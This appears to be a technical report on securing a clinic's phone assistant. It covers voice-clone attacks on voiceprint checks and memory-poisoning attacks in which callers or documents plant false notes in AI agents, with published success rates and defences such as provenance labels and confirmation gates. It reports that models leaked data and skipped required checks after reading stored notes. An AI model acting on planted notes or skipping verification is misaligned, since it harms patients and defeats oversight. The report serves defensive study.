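A false-accept rate describes a single comparison, so the risk depends on how many comparisons the software makes. Suppose the clinic stores 5,000 voiceprints. If a caller says she is Anna, the software can check her voice against Anna's voiceprint alone, and at a rate of 0.01% a stranger passes once in 10,000 attempts. If the software instead searches all 5,000 to find out who is calling, the stranger has 5,000 chances to match somebody. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one match is

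1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5,000 ≈ 39%.

On the hypothetical day with 40 unknown callers, the search would match about 16 of them to a patient. Checking each caller against one voiceprint would produce about one false match a year.

The comparisons won't be fully independent, because a stranger who sounds like one patient may also sound like that patient's sisters. This clustering lowers the chance that a stranger matches at least one voiceprint. Even without clustering, that chance can't exceed 50%, because a stranger produces an average of 0.5 matches (5,000 × 0.0001). To bring it below 1%, the clinic would need a false-accept rate of about one in 500,000 per comparison, which would require a higher threshold that rejects more genuine patients.

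A phone number helps because it narrows the search. If three people share Anna's landline, a stranger's chance of matching one of them is only 0.03%. The software could also use their voiceprints to help tell the three apart, though relatives can sound alike.

Searching suits a short list of known abusers, who can change their number more easily than their natural voice. AWS's *Amazon Connect Voice ID speaker, watchlist, and fraudster management APIs* describes how Amazon's service let operators register fraudsters as well as enrol customers. With 20 voices on the clinic's list, an innocent caller has a 0.2% chance of matching one. At 100 calls a day, that means one false alarm every five days, rising to two a day with 200 voices. As with a list of blocked numbers, a match should send the caller to a member of staff.

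### How often cloned voices pass

All these figures assume that strangers use their own voices. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested cloned voices instead. They trained a verifier with a widely used design, ECAPA-TDNN, on more than a million recorded utterances and set its threshold for a false-accept rate of 0.01%. They then trained three free cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, 25 men and 25 women. Each system produced 20 minutes of fake speech per person.

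| Cloning system | Input | Training time per voice | Average similarity to the real speaker | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text | About 2 hours | 0.679 | 82.7% |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text | About 10 minutes | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| RVC | Another person's speech | About 2 hours | 0.558 | 43.1% |

The verifier accepted clones from Bert-VITS2 more than 8,000 times as often as it was set to accept strangers.

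Raising the threshold wouldn't help much. Hong and colleagues say two genuine recordings of the same person typically score 0.6 to 0.8. They don't state their threshold, but slightly under half of the RVC clones passed and slightly over half of the GPT-SoVITS clones did, so it lies between 0.56 and 0.60 if scores spread evenly around their averages. To reject even half of the Bert-VITS2 clones, the clinic would have to raise the threshold to about 0.68, which is well inside the genuine range and would cause many real patients to fail too.

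Cloning a voice also takes little recorded speech and can be cheap. The researchers say half a minute to two minutes of speech is enough for GPT-SoVITS, and one to five minutes for Bert-VITS2. They also priced commercial services, which they didn't test against the verifier, and found that the cost per voice ranges from about $0.73 at ElevenLabs to about $645 at Aliyun. However, the acceptance rates come from clones trained on 20 minutes of speech, so a clone made from one short voicemail might be accepted less often.

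Other details make the rates hard to apply to phone calls. The abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the verifier described in the experiment is one the researchers trained themselves, and they don't report how many genuine speakers it rejected. They also didn't play the clones to it over a phone connection. Phone networks discard part of the sound, which might hide a clone's flaws or spoil the likeness, so the rate on real calls could be higher or lower.

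Most tests on real phone lines are demonstrations by journalists. In 2023, the reporter Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a voice clone that ElevenLabs' software made from about five minutes of his speech (IT Brew, *Voice generation AI blows through bank's voice ID security*, 2023). A Guardian Australia reporter needed four minutes of speech to pass a voice check used by the Australian Taxation Office and the welfare agency Centrelink (Biometric Update, *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*). In November 2024, Shari Vahl of the BBC also used a clone to get past a bank's voice check (Devlin, *Voice Cloning Tech Is Breaking Customer Authentication Systems*, 2024). These cases show that clones can pass a working bank's voice check over the phone, but not how often they do.

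Many of the best-known voice frauds deceived a person without having to pass a voiceprint check, so they don't show how well voiceprints work. Kamel and colleagues cite three such frauds, including the 2024 case in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent $25 million to fraudsters after a fake video call.

Besides cloning, Kamel and colleagues cover attacks that poison the recordings used to train a verifier and attacks that add faint noise to make it mistake one speaker for another. The noise attack works well for someone with full access to the model but often fails once the sound has travelled through the air. Cloning needs no such access, which makes it the more likely threat to a clinic. The survey also describes newer verifiers in which a language model processes the audio and outputs its verdict as text. A caller might be able to change that verdict by speaking instructions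 to the model, so the clinic should use an ordinary verifier that sends a score straight to its code.

### Detecting a clone

A second program can look for signs that software produced the speech. Hong and colleagues trained such a detector on output from their three cloning systems and measured its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. The rate was 0.83% with new speakers and the same three systems. It rose to 24.84% when they added speech from eight systems the detector had not been trained on. The second test used only 169 fake recordings and 157 real ones, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

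At an error rate of 25%, the clinic's detector would wrongly flag 15 of its 60 known callers every day and still miss a quarter of the clones. A flag would only about triple the chance that a voice is a clone.

Moderately loud background noise also raised the error rate, from 0.83% to 16.24%, but adding artificial noise during training reduced it to 2.55%. It is harder for developers to prepare a detector for future cloning systems. Hong and colleagues also found that MP3 or OGG compression made little difference, and they suggest that the detector would therefore cope with phone banking. However, MP3 and OGG are formats for storing sound, and phone networks use different ones.

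Staff can't be expected to detect a cloned voice by ear. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites a study in which listeners recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, and mistook a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. A receptionist who has known Anna for years might do better, but staff won't know most of the clinic's patients that well.

### Why banks still use voice

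In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that accepting a voiceprint as authentication was "a crazy thing to still be doing", because AI had "fully defeated" it (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Says AI Has 'Defeated' Bank Voice ID Protections*). Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, reports that OpenAI had already urged businesses in April 2024 to phase out voice authentication, ahead of its own voice-cloning tool, which it had still not released 16 months later.

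The American broker Schwab disagrees. In Schwab's *The Evolution of AI Fraud* (2026), its director of voice products says that if a spoofed call sounds like the customer, "the technology knows it's not". The system also examines the caller's phone company, device and network, and listens to the background for signs of a recording, so even an attacker with a perfect voice clone would have to pass those checks. But Schwab publishes no error rates, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the extra checks add.

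BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* quotes a more modest argument from Santander, which said it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID and considered it more secure than security questions. That seems plausible for large-scale attacks, because a fraudster can buy thousands of people's birthdays and addresses from one data leak but needs a recording of each person to clone their voice. In KQED's *Why Does My Bank Want My Voice to Login?*, James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, likewise argues that identity thieves prefer easier methods. This is less reassuring for the clinic, because the person who wants Anna's results may be a former partner who already has many of her voice messages.

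Banks also describe voice as one layer among several. The other layers help only if the caller has to pass them too. Suppose a clone passes the voice check 80% of the time, and the attacker can answer the security questions 10% of the time. If the two are independent, the attacker succeeds 8% of the time when the bank requires both and 82% of the time when it accepts either.

Some banks require another check alongside the caller's voice, while others let voice replace one. Wells Fargo told KQED that a voiceprint alone never opens an account. Jim Mortensen, a fraud adviser quoted in American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, recommends combining voice with a PIN or a security question. HSBC advertises that customers who use their voice don't need their security number. Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* says the bank falls back on security questions or a password when the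 voice check fails, so an attacker can choose whichever is easier at that first step. In 2019 Santander announced a system that checks for a known phone number and a short spoken phrase, with no security number to key in. The caller needs both, but neither is secret, and an attacker may be able to fake both in the same call.

The clearest withdrawals have come from suppliers. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* dates the closure of Amazon's service to 20 May 2026. Google had removed its product, Speaker ID, from its website the previous summer. Matt Smallman, a consultant, told Mitchell that as fake speech became harder to detect, a successful attack would have done more damage to both companies' reputations. He added that neither product had sold well to top-tier banks, so the closures don't reflect security concerns alone.

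Smallman also expected Microsoft's older voice product to fade. A year later, Microsoft announced a new one for its call-centre software. The new product can check callers who are talking to an AI agent. *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (Microsoft, 2026) describes it as part of a strategy that also includes security questions and, optionally, one-time passwords. Microsoft set general release for 15 September 2026 in a companion notice.

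Most financial firms have kept voice ID. HSBC, Ulster Bank and Halifax still offered it in the summer of 2026, and Halifax's *Voice ID* shows that the bank used the same passphrase as HSBC. PLANADVISER's *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey* lists five American firms that use voice tools, including Fidelity and the pension provider TIAA, which says it also has staff who watch for unusual calls. Some of the assurances to customers now look outdated. Ulster Bank tells them that "nobody can copy your voiceprint", and Fidelity makes a similar promise. That may be true of the encrypted file, but an attacker needs only a voice that produces a similar vector.

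### A known number with an unfamiliar voice

For the clinic, the value of a matching voice depends on how many impostors use voice clones. Suppose, as before, that one in 100 requests to move an appointment comes from an impostor using a patient's number, and that the verifier accepts 95% of genuine patients. If no impostors use clones, impostors make about one in a million of the requests with a matching voice. If they all use clones that pass 82.7% of the time, they make one in 115, which is hardly better than one in 100 and still above the clinic's limit of one in 200. If half use clones, the share is one in 228, just within the limit. But if the clinic began to accept matching voices, the other half would have a reason to start using clones.

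A mismatch is more useful. An impostor who uses their own voice will almost always cause one, while about 5% of Anna's calls will. A mismatch therefore makes that kind of impostor about 20 times as likely.

Most warnings will still come from innocent calls. If relatives make three of the 60 daily calls from known numbers, and 5% of the other 57 fail the comparison, the clinic will get about six warnings a day. If one in 10,000 calls comes from an impostor, the clinic will get one such call every 167 working days, after roughly 1,000 false warnings. Staff who had to investigate every warning would soon stop paying attention to them.

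The mismatches would also disproportionately affect people who are ill. Lloyds warns customers that a temporarily impaired voice can fail the check, and the ATO's *Privacy notice voice biometrics* advises people whose voices have changed to delete their voiceprint and enrol again. A clinic gets calls from patients with throat infections and from some whose speech has changed after a stroke.

The clinic can cope with this if a mismatch leads only to a request for the passcode. Six callers a day then spend a few extra seconds giving it, and a patient with a hoarse voice who gives the right digits has her usual access. Anna's son can't give them, but he can still leave a message like any other caller. The guarantee about test results still holds, because a stored voiceprint can add a check but never remove one, and the correct passcode overrides a mismatch.

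A voice match is evidence that Anna is calling only if the stored voice is hers. If the software made her voiceprint using the first call from her number, and an impostor made that call, the software could later recognise the impostor and not Anna. The clinic should therefore enrol her, with her consent, only during a call in which she has given her passcode, and let the software update the voiceprint only during such a call.

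The assistant also has to hear a few seconds of speech before it can compare voices, so it can't open with "Hello, Anna". If the voice matches, the code should not pass the result on to staff, who could take a match from a good voice clone as proof of identity.

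## Whether callers can plant false notes, and which defences stop them

An impostor who calls from Anna's number can plant a false note even if she learns nothing on the call. Suppose she says that Anna now wants her reminders sent to a different phone. The software summarises the call and saves the summary in Anna's record. If the assistant later treats the new number as a fact about Anna, the impostor has poisoned its memory without needing a passcode.

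### How a claim becomes a fact

A caller's false claim can affect a later call only if the summarising model keeps it, the software stores it, a later search retrieves it, and the assistant relies on it. Along the way, it can lose the words that showed it was only a claim. For example, "caller asked us to use a new number for Anna" can become "new number for reminders".

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which AI agents write to memory. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing policy of saving useful information, summarise a session when it ends or grows too long, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Phone assistants that summarise every call use the third, so a caller can get a claim saved without asking the assistant to remember it, as long as it sounds worth noting.

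According to *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), the earlier AgentPoison attack (2024) tampered with an agent's memory store directly, while the MINJA attack (2025) planted false records through ordinary queries alone. Das and colleagues consider malicious users less realistic than their own scenario, in which the user is honest and the attacker sends an email. That makes sense for a personal assistant with one owner, but a clinic takes calls from anybody, so it should expect malicious users, as in MINJA.

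### What the 2026 experiments found

Das and colleagues built a simulated email assistant with long-term memory. The attacker sends one email, and when the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, it saves the email's hidden instructions to its memory. These have no effect until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as health or tax. The assistant then forwards the user's message to the attacker. A program refined each malicious email for up to 40 rounds, and the researchers tested the best version on new cases.

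Researchers tested the attack on four kinds of memory: an editable list of facts, facts extracted by a separate model, a searchable archive of past conversations, and the recent conversation kept in full. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory, and 15% to 85% of the time against GPT-5-mini. A patient who rings once a month would take more than eight years to reach 100 sessions.

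How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the model, though. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran the benchmark on four other models. With the searchable archive and no defence, attacks succeeded 80% of the time against Kimi-K2.5, 20% against GPT-5.4, 10% against GLM-5 and 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Measuring each step of an attack separately shows where it is likely to fail. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents to make assistants save a false memory about their user. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it saved false preferences and beliefs in 99.8% of cases. When a separate model wrote the notes afterwards, which is closer to how Twilio's example works, the figure was 75.0%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 64.2% and 13.6%.

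Later questions on the same subject brought up the false memory 90% to 95% of the time, and unrelated questions did so 3% to 8% of the time. Once the memory was in its context, GPT-5.5 relied on it in 54% of related conversations. With a separate note-writer, the whole attack would therefore succeed about 37% of the time (0.750 × 0.92 × 0.54).

In that experiment, the attacker had to wait for the user to raise the right subject. An impostor on the phone can call back and raise it herself, so getting the false note retrieved is less of an obstacle.

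*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what a caller could do. In its 1,227 benchmark cases, the false information arrives through the user's own messages, a tool's output or another AI agent. The ten models tested gave the correct answer 94.4% of the time without adversarial notes, but gave the attacker's answer 62.6% of the time with them. User messages did less damage than the other two routes.

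Some of these attacks spread the false information over several contacts. At the clinic, one note might record that Anna's sister helps her, another that the sister has a new phone, and a third that the family prefers messages to go to that phone. The notes could redirect Anna's messages only in combination. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted records and repeated the task, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became correct, which is good evidence that the records caused the errors.

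The design of an assistant's memory can matter as much as the model. Dash and colleagues tried 3,240 attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, which ran the same model. OpenClaw stored the malicious content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Stored content then affected a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Combining the two steps for each class of attack gives an average success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

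Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads stored memories only when it runs a search. An assistant that loads a caller's history before greeting them is more like Hermes. Loading only harmless details until the caller gives the passcode already protects Anna's privacy, and it would also keep most false notes out of the context until then.

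### What a caller could attempt

Most of these attacks need more than a phone.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Could a caller attempt it? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Access to the memory store | No |
| MINJA | Ordinary messages to the assistant | Yes |
| Trojan Hippo | An email the assistant reads, and a tool that sends data out | Only if the assistant also reads incoming mail |
| *Hidden in Memory* | A document or web page the assistant reads | Only if the caller can also supply one |
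| *MemPoison*, user messages | One or more conversations | Yes |
| *MemPoison*, other routes | Influence over a tool's output or another agent | Sometimes |

The last row is marked "sometimes" because tools can return text that a caller wrote. For example, a patient might type a reason for their visit into the clinic's online booking form. When the assistant looks up the appointment, it reads those words as output from the clinic's own system. Dash and colleagues exclude memory shared between users and attackers who pose as users, so their rates don't apply directly to a dishonest caller.

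None of these studies tested an assistant that answers phone calls. Their attack success rates could be too high for the clinic, because speech recognition may discard the formatting that a carefully optimised attack relies on, although a plain lie about a new phone number doesn't need any formatting. The rates could also be too low, because a caller can listen to the assistant's replies and adapt.

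The clinic could adapt the two-call test it would use to measure goodwill. Testers would plant a false claim in the first call and record separately whether the software stores it, whether a later search retrieves it and whether the assistant acts on it.

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, shows how such a test can mislead. Three of the 29 model versions tested never sent data to the attacker in 40 runs each, but the final task had asked only for a draft email. When Leong supplied the content and asked the models to send it, the three leaked data in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs. The clinic's testers should therefore make a request that gives the assistant a real chance to misuse the note.

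### Warning the model

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to save memories from untrusted material. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a plain warning barely helped GPT-5.5, which still saved the false memory 94.6% of the time. A warning refined by automated search reduced this to 1.2%, but the rate rose to 15.2% when the attacker adapted to it. For Kimi-K2.6, the attacker's adaptation raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%.

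Leong tested warnings after the malicious instruction was already in memory. Rules against sending data to unfamiliar addresses failed to protect seven of nine open models. Removing the tool for recalling memories protected eight of the nine. In a separate test, however, some models without the tool found the instruction again in the searchable archive it had come from. If the clinic deletes a false note but keeps a searchable transcript of the call, its assistant could likewise find the false information there.

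Warnings about documents also don't work well for phone calls. An email assistant can be told to trust its owner and not the inbox, but nearly everything worth noting in a call comes from the caller. If the clinic told its model to save nothing a caller says, it would have almost no caller notes.

### Filtering notes when they are written or read

A filter can check each note before the software stores it, or choose which stored notes the model sees later. Gao and colleagues compared both kinds. The figures show how often the models gave the attacker's answer.

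| Defence | All attacks | One false record | Pieces spread over several records | Harmless until a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| When writing: check consistency | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| When writing: a model judges each note | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| When reading: favour reliable sources | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Combination of filters | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

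The filters lower accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than one percentage point. The consistency check works well against a single false record but misses many attacks made of several pieces, because each piece looks fine when it arrives. The filter that favours reliable sources when reading does little against a single false record, but it works better against attacks in pieces, which fail if even one piece stays out of the context.

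A consistency check that rejects contradictions would also block updates from honest patients at the clinic when they change phones, addresses or doctors. If Anna's record is nearly empty, an impostor's false claim contradicts nothing and passes the check, which may then reject Anna's own correction later.

Filters designed to catch commands aimed at the model are less useful against lies. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable patterns but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. At the 42.5% detection rate, an impostor who tells two such lies has an 82% chance of getting at least one past the filter, if the attempts are independent.

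A stricter setting may not solve this. Louck tested a filter in which a model scored stored items for maliciousness, using a range of cut-offs. The filter stopped every attack with disguised harmful content only when it also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest cut-off that allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9% of attacks still succeeded.

Das and colleagues tested broader rules, whose effectiveness depends on who the untrusted party is. One rule stores only the user's messages, which cut attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro to 10% or less because the malicious email never entered memory. On a phone line, an attacker who calls is the user, so this rule would store the attacker's words and discard the assistant's. Another rule stores nothing from a session that contains untrusted material. For the clinic, that would mean storing nothing from any call in which the caller hadn't proved who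 they were.

The strictest rule marks a session as tainted once the assistant has read untrusted material, including old notes made from it, and then blocks every tool that sends data out. No attack succeeded against this rule, but the assistant could no longer reply to an email it had read. Similarly, the clinic's assistant might be unable to send Anna a confirmation after reading her notes.

### Keeping callers' notes apart

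Strictly separating callers' notes limits whom a false note can affect. If the code loads only the notes filed under the current caller's number, someone who calls from her own phone can plant false notes in her own record but not in Anna's. The code must apply this restriction before searching for relevant notes, because a search across all patients' notes might find a stranger's note that closely matches Anna's question.

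Separation fails if the assistant also learns general lessons from its calls. Hermes can turn a completed task into a procedure for future ones, and Dash and colleagues got malicious steps into such procedures in 58% of attempts. If the clinic's assistant saved a "lesson" that callers from a certain laboratory don't need a passcode, one dishonest caller could affect every patient. Staff should write any procedures that apply to everyone.

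Separation also does nothing about an impostor who spoofs Anna's number or borrows her phone, because the software files her words under Anna's record.

### Binding a note to its origin

Filters try to judge whether a note is true or malicious. Louck's system, TMA-NM, published in June 2026, instead controls what a note can authorise, based on where it came from. It works in four steps:

1. **Labelling:** When the software writes a note, a monitor outside the model labels it according to the channel it came through. Information from an authenticated user or a trusted tool can support an action. The agent's own notes can only inform, and outside material can't authorise anything.
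2. **Inheritance:** If the model summarises untrusted material, the summary stays untrusted however official it sounds. The same goes for a trusted tool's output if any of its inputs were untrusted.
3. **Checking:** Before a consequential action, code looks at the detail that matters, such as the address to which data will go. If that detail came from an untrusted note, the code blocks the action unless at least two independent trusted sources confirm the detail, or the user approves this exact action.
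4. **Logging:** The monitor records each decision in a chain of hashes (short digital fingerprints), so later changes to the record are detectable.

Suppose the clinic labels callers as an outside source. When the impostor gives a new number for Anna's reminders, the software can store it. If the assistant later tries to text that number, the code traces it to an untrusted note and blocks the message. Saying that the front desk has confirmed the number doesn't help the impostor, because that claim carries the same label as the rest of her call.

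Louck recreated four published memory attacks and ran them on eight models. Without a defence, 38.2% of attempts succeeded. With the TMA-NM defence, none of 1,152 attempts did, and the agents completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks with or without it. In another test, when Louck removed the defence's origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defence. When Louck removed the route for confirming untrusted details, no attacks succeeded, but the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77%.

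Ordinary code refuses any action that rests on an untrusted label, which makes the zero less surprising. The runs are a useful check that the code works, but they can't measure how often a real clinic would apply the wrong label. Louck's protection also doesn't cover harmless-looking answers, so a false note can still affect what the assistant says.

The two confirming sources also have to be independent. In Louck's tests, when two sources were required, attacks that compromised only one never succeeded. Attacks that compromised two succeeded 67% of the time, unless the two shared an owner or an upstream source and the monitor counted them as one. The clinic should likewise count Anna's caller ID and a code texted to her phone as one source, because someone who takes over her number controls both.

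### Confirming exact values

PerMIT, which Jiang and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps untrusted memory away from the model that acts. One model plans the work and uses the tools, while a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted memory. When the second model finds something relevant, the first receives a reference to it but can't read the contents.

The system must pass a confirmation gate before it opens the envelope or uses its contents in a sensitive action. The gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original request. A person, a checking model or both can then accept or reject the value.

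Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on the Trojan Hippo attacks with three checking models, and no attack succeeded against any of four main models. This is only modest evidence that the checkers work, because attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time even when the gate accepted everything. Most of the protection in this test seems to come from separating the two models. Weak checkers made the assistant less useful, mainly by rejecting harmless values.

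A clinic would need to change how PerMIT reuses confirmed values. After a user confirms a value for a particular tool, PerMIT can use it with that tool again without asking, even for another purpose. If Anna approved her sister's number for a text about parking, the assistant could later text Anna's test results to that number. Louck's approvals are safer for this because each works only once, for one exact action.

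### What the proofs cover

Both systems have computer-checked theorems. Louck used a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. Louck's simplified system had three memory slots and up to two sessions, and required two trusted sources for confirmation.

Within that model, Louck proved that an attacker can defeat any gate that decides from a note's content, or from a record of its sources that can be lost when an AI model rewrites the note. Louck also proved that an attack can succeed without origin labels fixed at the time of writing, but that with such labels and the rules on inheritance and confirmation, none of the 3,270 reachable states contains a successful attack. Louck extends this last result to any number of notes and sessions, but only part of that argument was checked by computer.

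PerMIT's proofs cover sessions of any length. Jiang and colleagues checked the main theorems for a single user in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The first, Action Integrity, states that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either one the user typed exactly or one the user confirmed for that tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, *r*₁ and *r*₂, that start alike and have the same user input and the same random choices, but may have different untrusted notes. If D(*r*) is everything shown and decided at the gate during a run, and B(*r*) is everything the acting model does, then

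D(*r*₁) = D(*r*₂) ⟹ B(*r*₁) = B(*r*₂).

This resembles Goguen and Meseguer's test of deleting some inputs and replaying the rest. Hidden notes can change what the assistant does only by first changing something visible at the gate.

Both sets of theorems assume that the system knows who its user is. Louck assumes that every channel is authenticated and labelled correctly, and that the attacker can't use the channel through which the user approves actions. Jiang and colleagues trust whatever the user types or confirms. These assumptions are reasonable for someone logged in to a private account, but on a phone line the same impostor may both give the information and confirm it.

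### The right number and the wrong person

When a note comes from a phone call, the system can at best tell which number the call came from. If the clinic labels everyone who calls from Anna's number as the user, an impostor's claims get Anna's authority, and the monitor preserves the wrong label. The theorem still holds, but it then protects the impostor's instructions.

The clinic could instead label every caller as an outside source. That is safe, but the assistant would then treat a phone number Anna gave after entering her passcode as no more reliable than one a stranger gave.

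A better label records what the caller proved. When the software writes a note, code could mark it as level 0 if the caller gave no passcode, level 1 if the caller gave the patient's passcode, or level 2 if the information came from the clinic's own records. A note based on several sources would get the lowest of their levels.

The assistant can use level 0 notes to help the conversation, but not to support an action that needs proof. A matching number, a level A signature or a familiar voice doesn't raise a note above level 0, because an impostor can have any of them.

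This rule causes a problem for systems that keep one running summary per caller, as Beside does. A single call without a passcode would lower the entire summary to level 0, including everything Anna had said after proving who she was. The clinic should keep separate summaries for calls with and without a passcode. It should also split a call where the caller gives the passcode, because someone else may have been speaking before that.

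These labels also let staff repair the damage. If Anna reports that she didn't make Monday's call, staff can delete every note that came from it. To do this properly, the software has to record which calls went into each summary, so that it can rebuild later summaries without Monday's call.

With these labels, a false note can support an action at the clinic only if the person who planted it had the patient's passcode or could tamper with the clinic's own records. If Anna has told her son her passcode, his claims get level 1. The labels preserve a record of how weak the evidence of identity was, but they can't strengthen it. Callers must still give the passcode on every call to get test results.

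### When true notes weaken the assistant

Even a true note from Anna herself can make an assistant less careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless personal memories make models more likely to answer harmful requests. The study tested five models with five memory systems, using the conversation histories of ten simulated people. The memory system supplied three memories with each request, and the comparison used the same prompt with no personal information.

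Memory raised the average rate of harmful answers in every combination, by 15.8% to 243.7% of the original rate. The rate rose from 14.5% to 24.5–29.3% for GPT-4o, and from 9.0% to 21.4–30.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the researchers added harmless conversations on one theme, such as money worries, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. This suggests that relevant memories make a bad request look reasonable, and that the longer prompt isn't the main cause.

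The results for privacy, which matters most to the clinic, are less clear. Memory made GPT-4o somewhat more likely to give harmful answers to privacy requests, but four of the five memory systems made DeepSeek-V3.2 less likely to do so. The study also used older models and didn't test whether they would release one patient's information to another person.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found a large effect in newer models. They gave models minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the model then wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, it faced a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as changing a payment, where a check would have revealed a problem.

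Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%. The effect was as strong for everyday tasks unrelated to coding.

Much of the problem arose when the models wrote the notes. Of 599 notes, 93% gave broader permission than the user had. But the models still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of cases when they were given the original conversation instead, so accurate notes aren't enough. The clinic also can't rely on reading the notes to find the dangerous ones, because how broad a note looked didn't consistently predict how much harm it did.

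Emotional notes also had an effect. After users had asked for kindness during a difficult time, Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29% of their incorrect maths solutions, up from 22%. After users had complained about careless feedback, Opus 4.7 found non-existent flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. At a clinic, a note that Anna was upset by a delay might make the assistant too accommodating, while a note about an earlier mistake might make it doubt a valid request. Neither study used phone calls, so the size of the effect on calls is unknown.

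If Anna says on Thursday that there's no need to confirm every little change, the clinic shouldn't leave a model to interpret this. The assistant can ask which changes she means, and code can store her answer as a setting that applies only to those, such as changes to the language of her reminders. That setting can't switch off the passcode check for her results, whatever the call summary contains.

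## What may be kept about a caller, and who may hear it

The clinic chose the assistant, its supplier and how long to keep notes, while Anna only dialled the clinic's number. She may not know that software summarises each call, and she can't easily go elsewhere if she objects.

The notes can harm Anna in three ways. The clinic may collect information she never agreed to give. The assistant may reveal it to an impostor or to someone who shares her phone. It may also repeat something she said for one purpose in a setting where it hurts her, for example by mentioning her debts in a letter to her employer. A passcode protects her mainly against impostors. It doesn't limit what the clinic collects, and the assistant can still repeat a note in the wrong setting after she has proved who she is.

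### What a greeting gives away

When Beside's receptionist knows a caller's name, it greets them by first name, with something like "Hi Mike". A plumber's regular customer will probably like this. But suppose Anna's husband finds an unfamiliar number in the call log of a phone they share and calls it. If a divorce lawyer's assistant answers "Hi Anna", he learns before saying a word that she has been talking to a divorce lawyer.

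A stranger can run the same test deliberately by displaying Anna's number on calls to every clinic in town and noting which one greets him as Anna. Beside has no separate setting for greeting callers by name, so a business that wants to keep the notes without the greeting has to clear the stored names one contact at a time.

Some call centres forbid their human staff to do this. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), which examines software that grades call-centre workers, reproduces an audit question headed "HIPAA Violation", under which workers fail if they state a customer's name, phone number or date of birth before the caller does. Meyer and colleagues gave their fictional bank's voice agents a similar instruction, which covered even the name on file.

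The clinic can avoid the problem by greeting everyone in the same way until they give a passcode. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) describes a lookup that similarly returns the same "not found" response whether a record doesn't exist or the person asking isn't allowed to see it. Even greeting Anna in her preferred language shows that the clinic has a record for her number, so a clinic that treats sensitive conditions could offer every caller a choice of languages instead.

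Liu's main proposal is a rule about who may hear a note. The software stores each note with the set of people who were present when it was recorded, *A*. If *V* is the set of people present now, the note may enter the model's context only if

*V* ⊆ *A*.

If Anna and her son both joined Monday's call, the assistant could use Monday's notes with either of them on Thursday. If her son was on the line, it couldn't use notes from a call with Anna alone. When the software can't tell who is present, it loads only public information.

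In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context. Liu acknowledges that this result follows from the design and doesn't measure resistance to attack. The rule also relies on the channel to identify the participants correctly, which a phone line can't do. The clinic should therefore treat a caller without a passcode as unknown. Even if Anna gives the right passcode, she may be on speakerphone, so the assistant should ask whether she can talk privately before it mentions her health.

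Models do much worse when they must decide themselves who may hear what. *GateMem* (2026) tested assistants that serve many people from one pool of notes, in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households. In the medical cases, assistants built on GPT-5.4 revealed protected information or failed to restrict their answer in 10.4% to 28.6% of the access tests, depending on the memory design. The best design gave the model the full history and answered 91.4% of legitimate questions correctly. A design that filtered notes by requester and policy had a similar violation rate, 10.9%, but answered only 37.1% of legitimate questions correctly.

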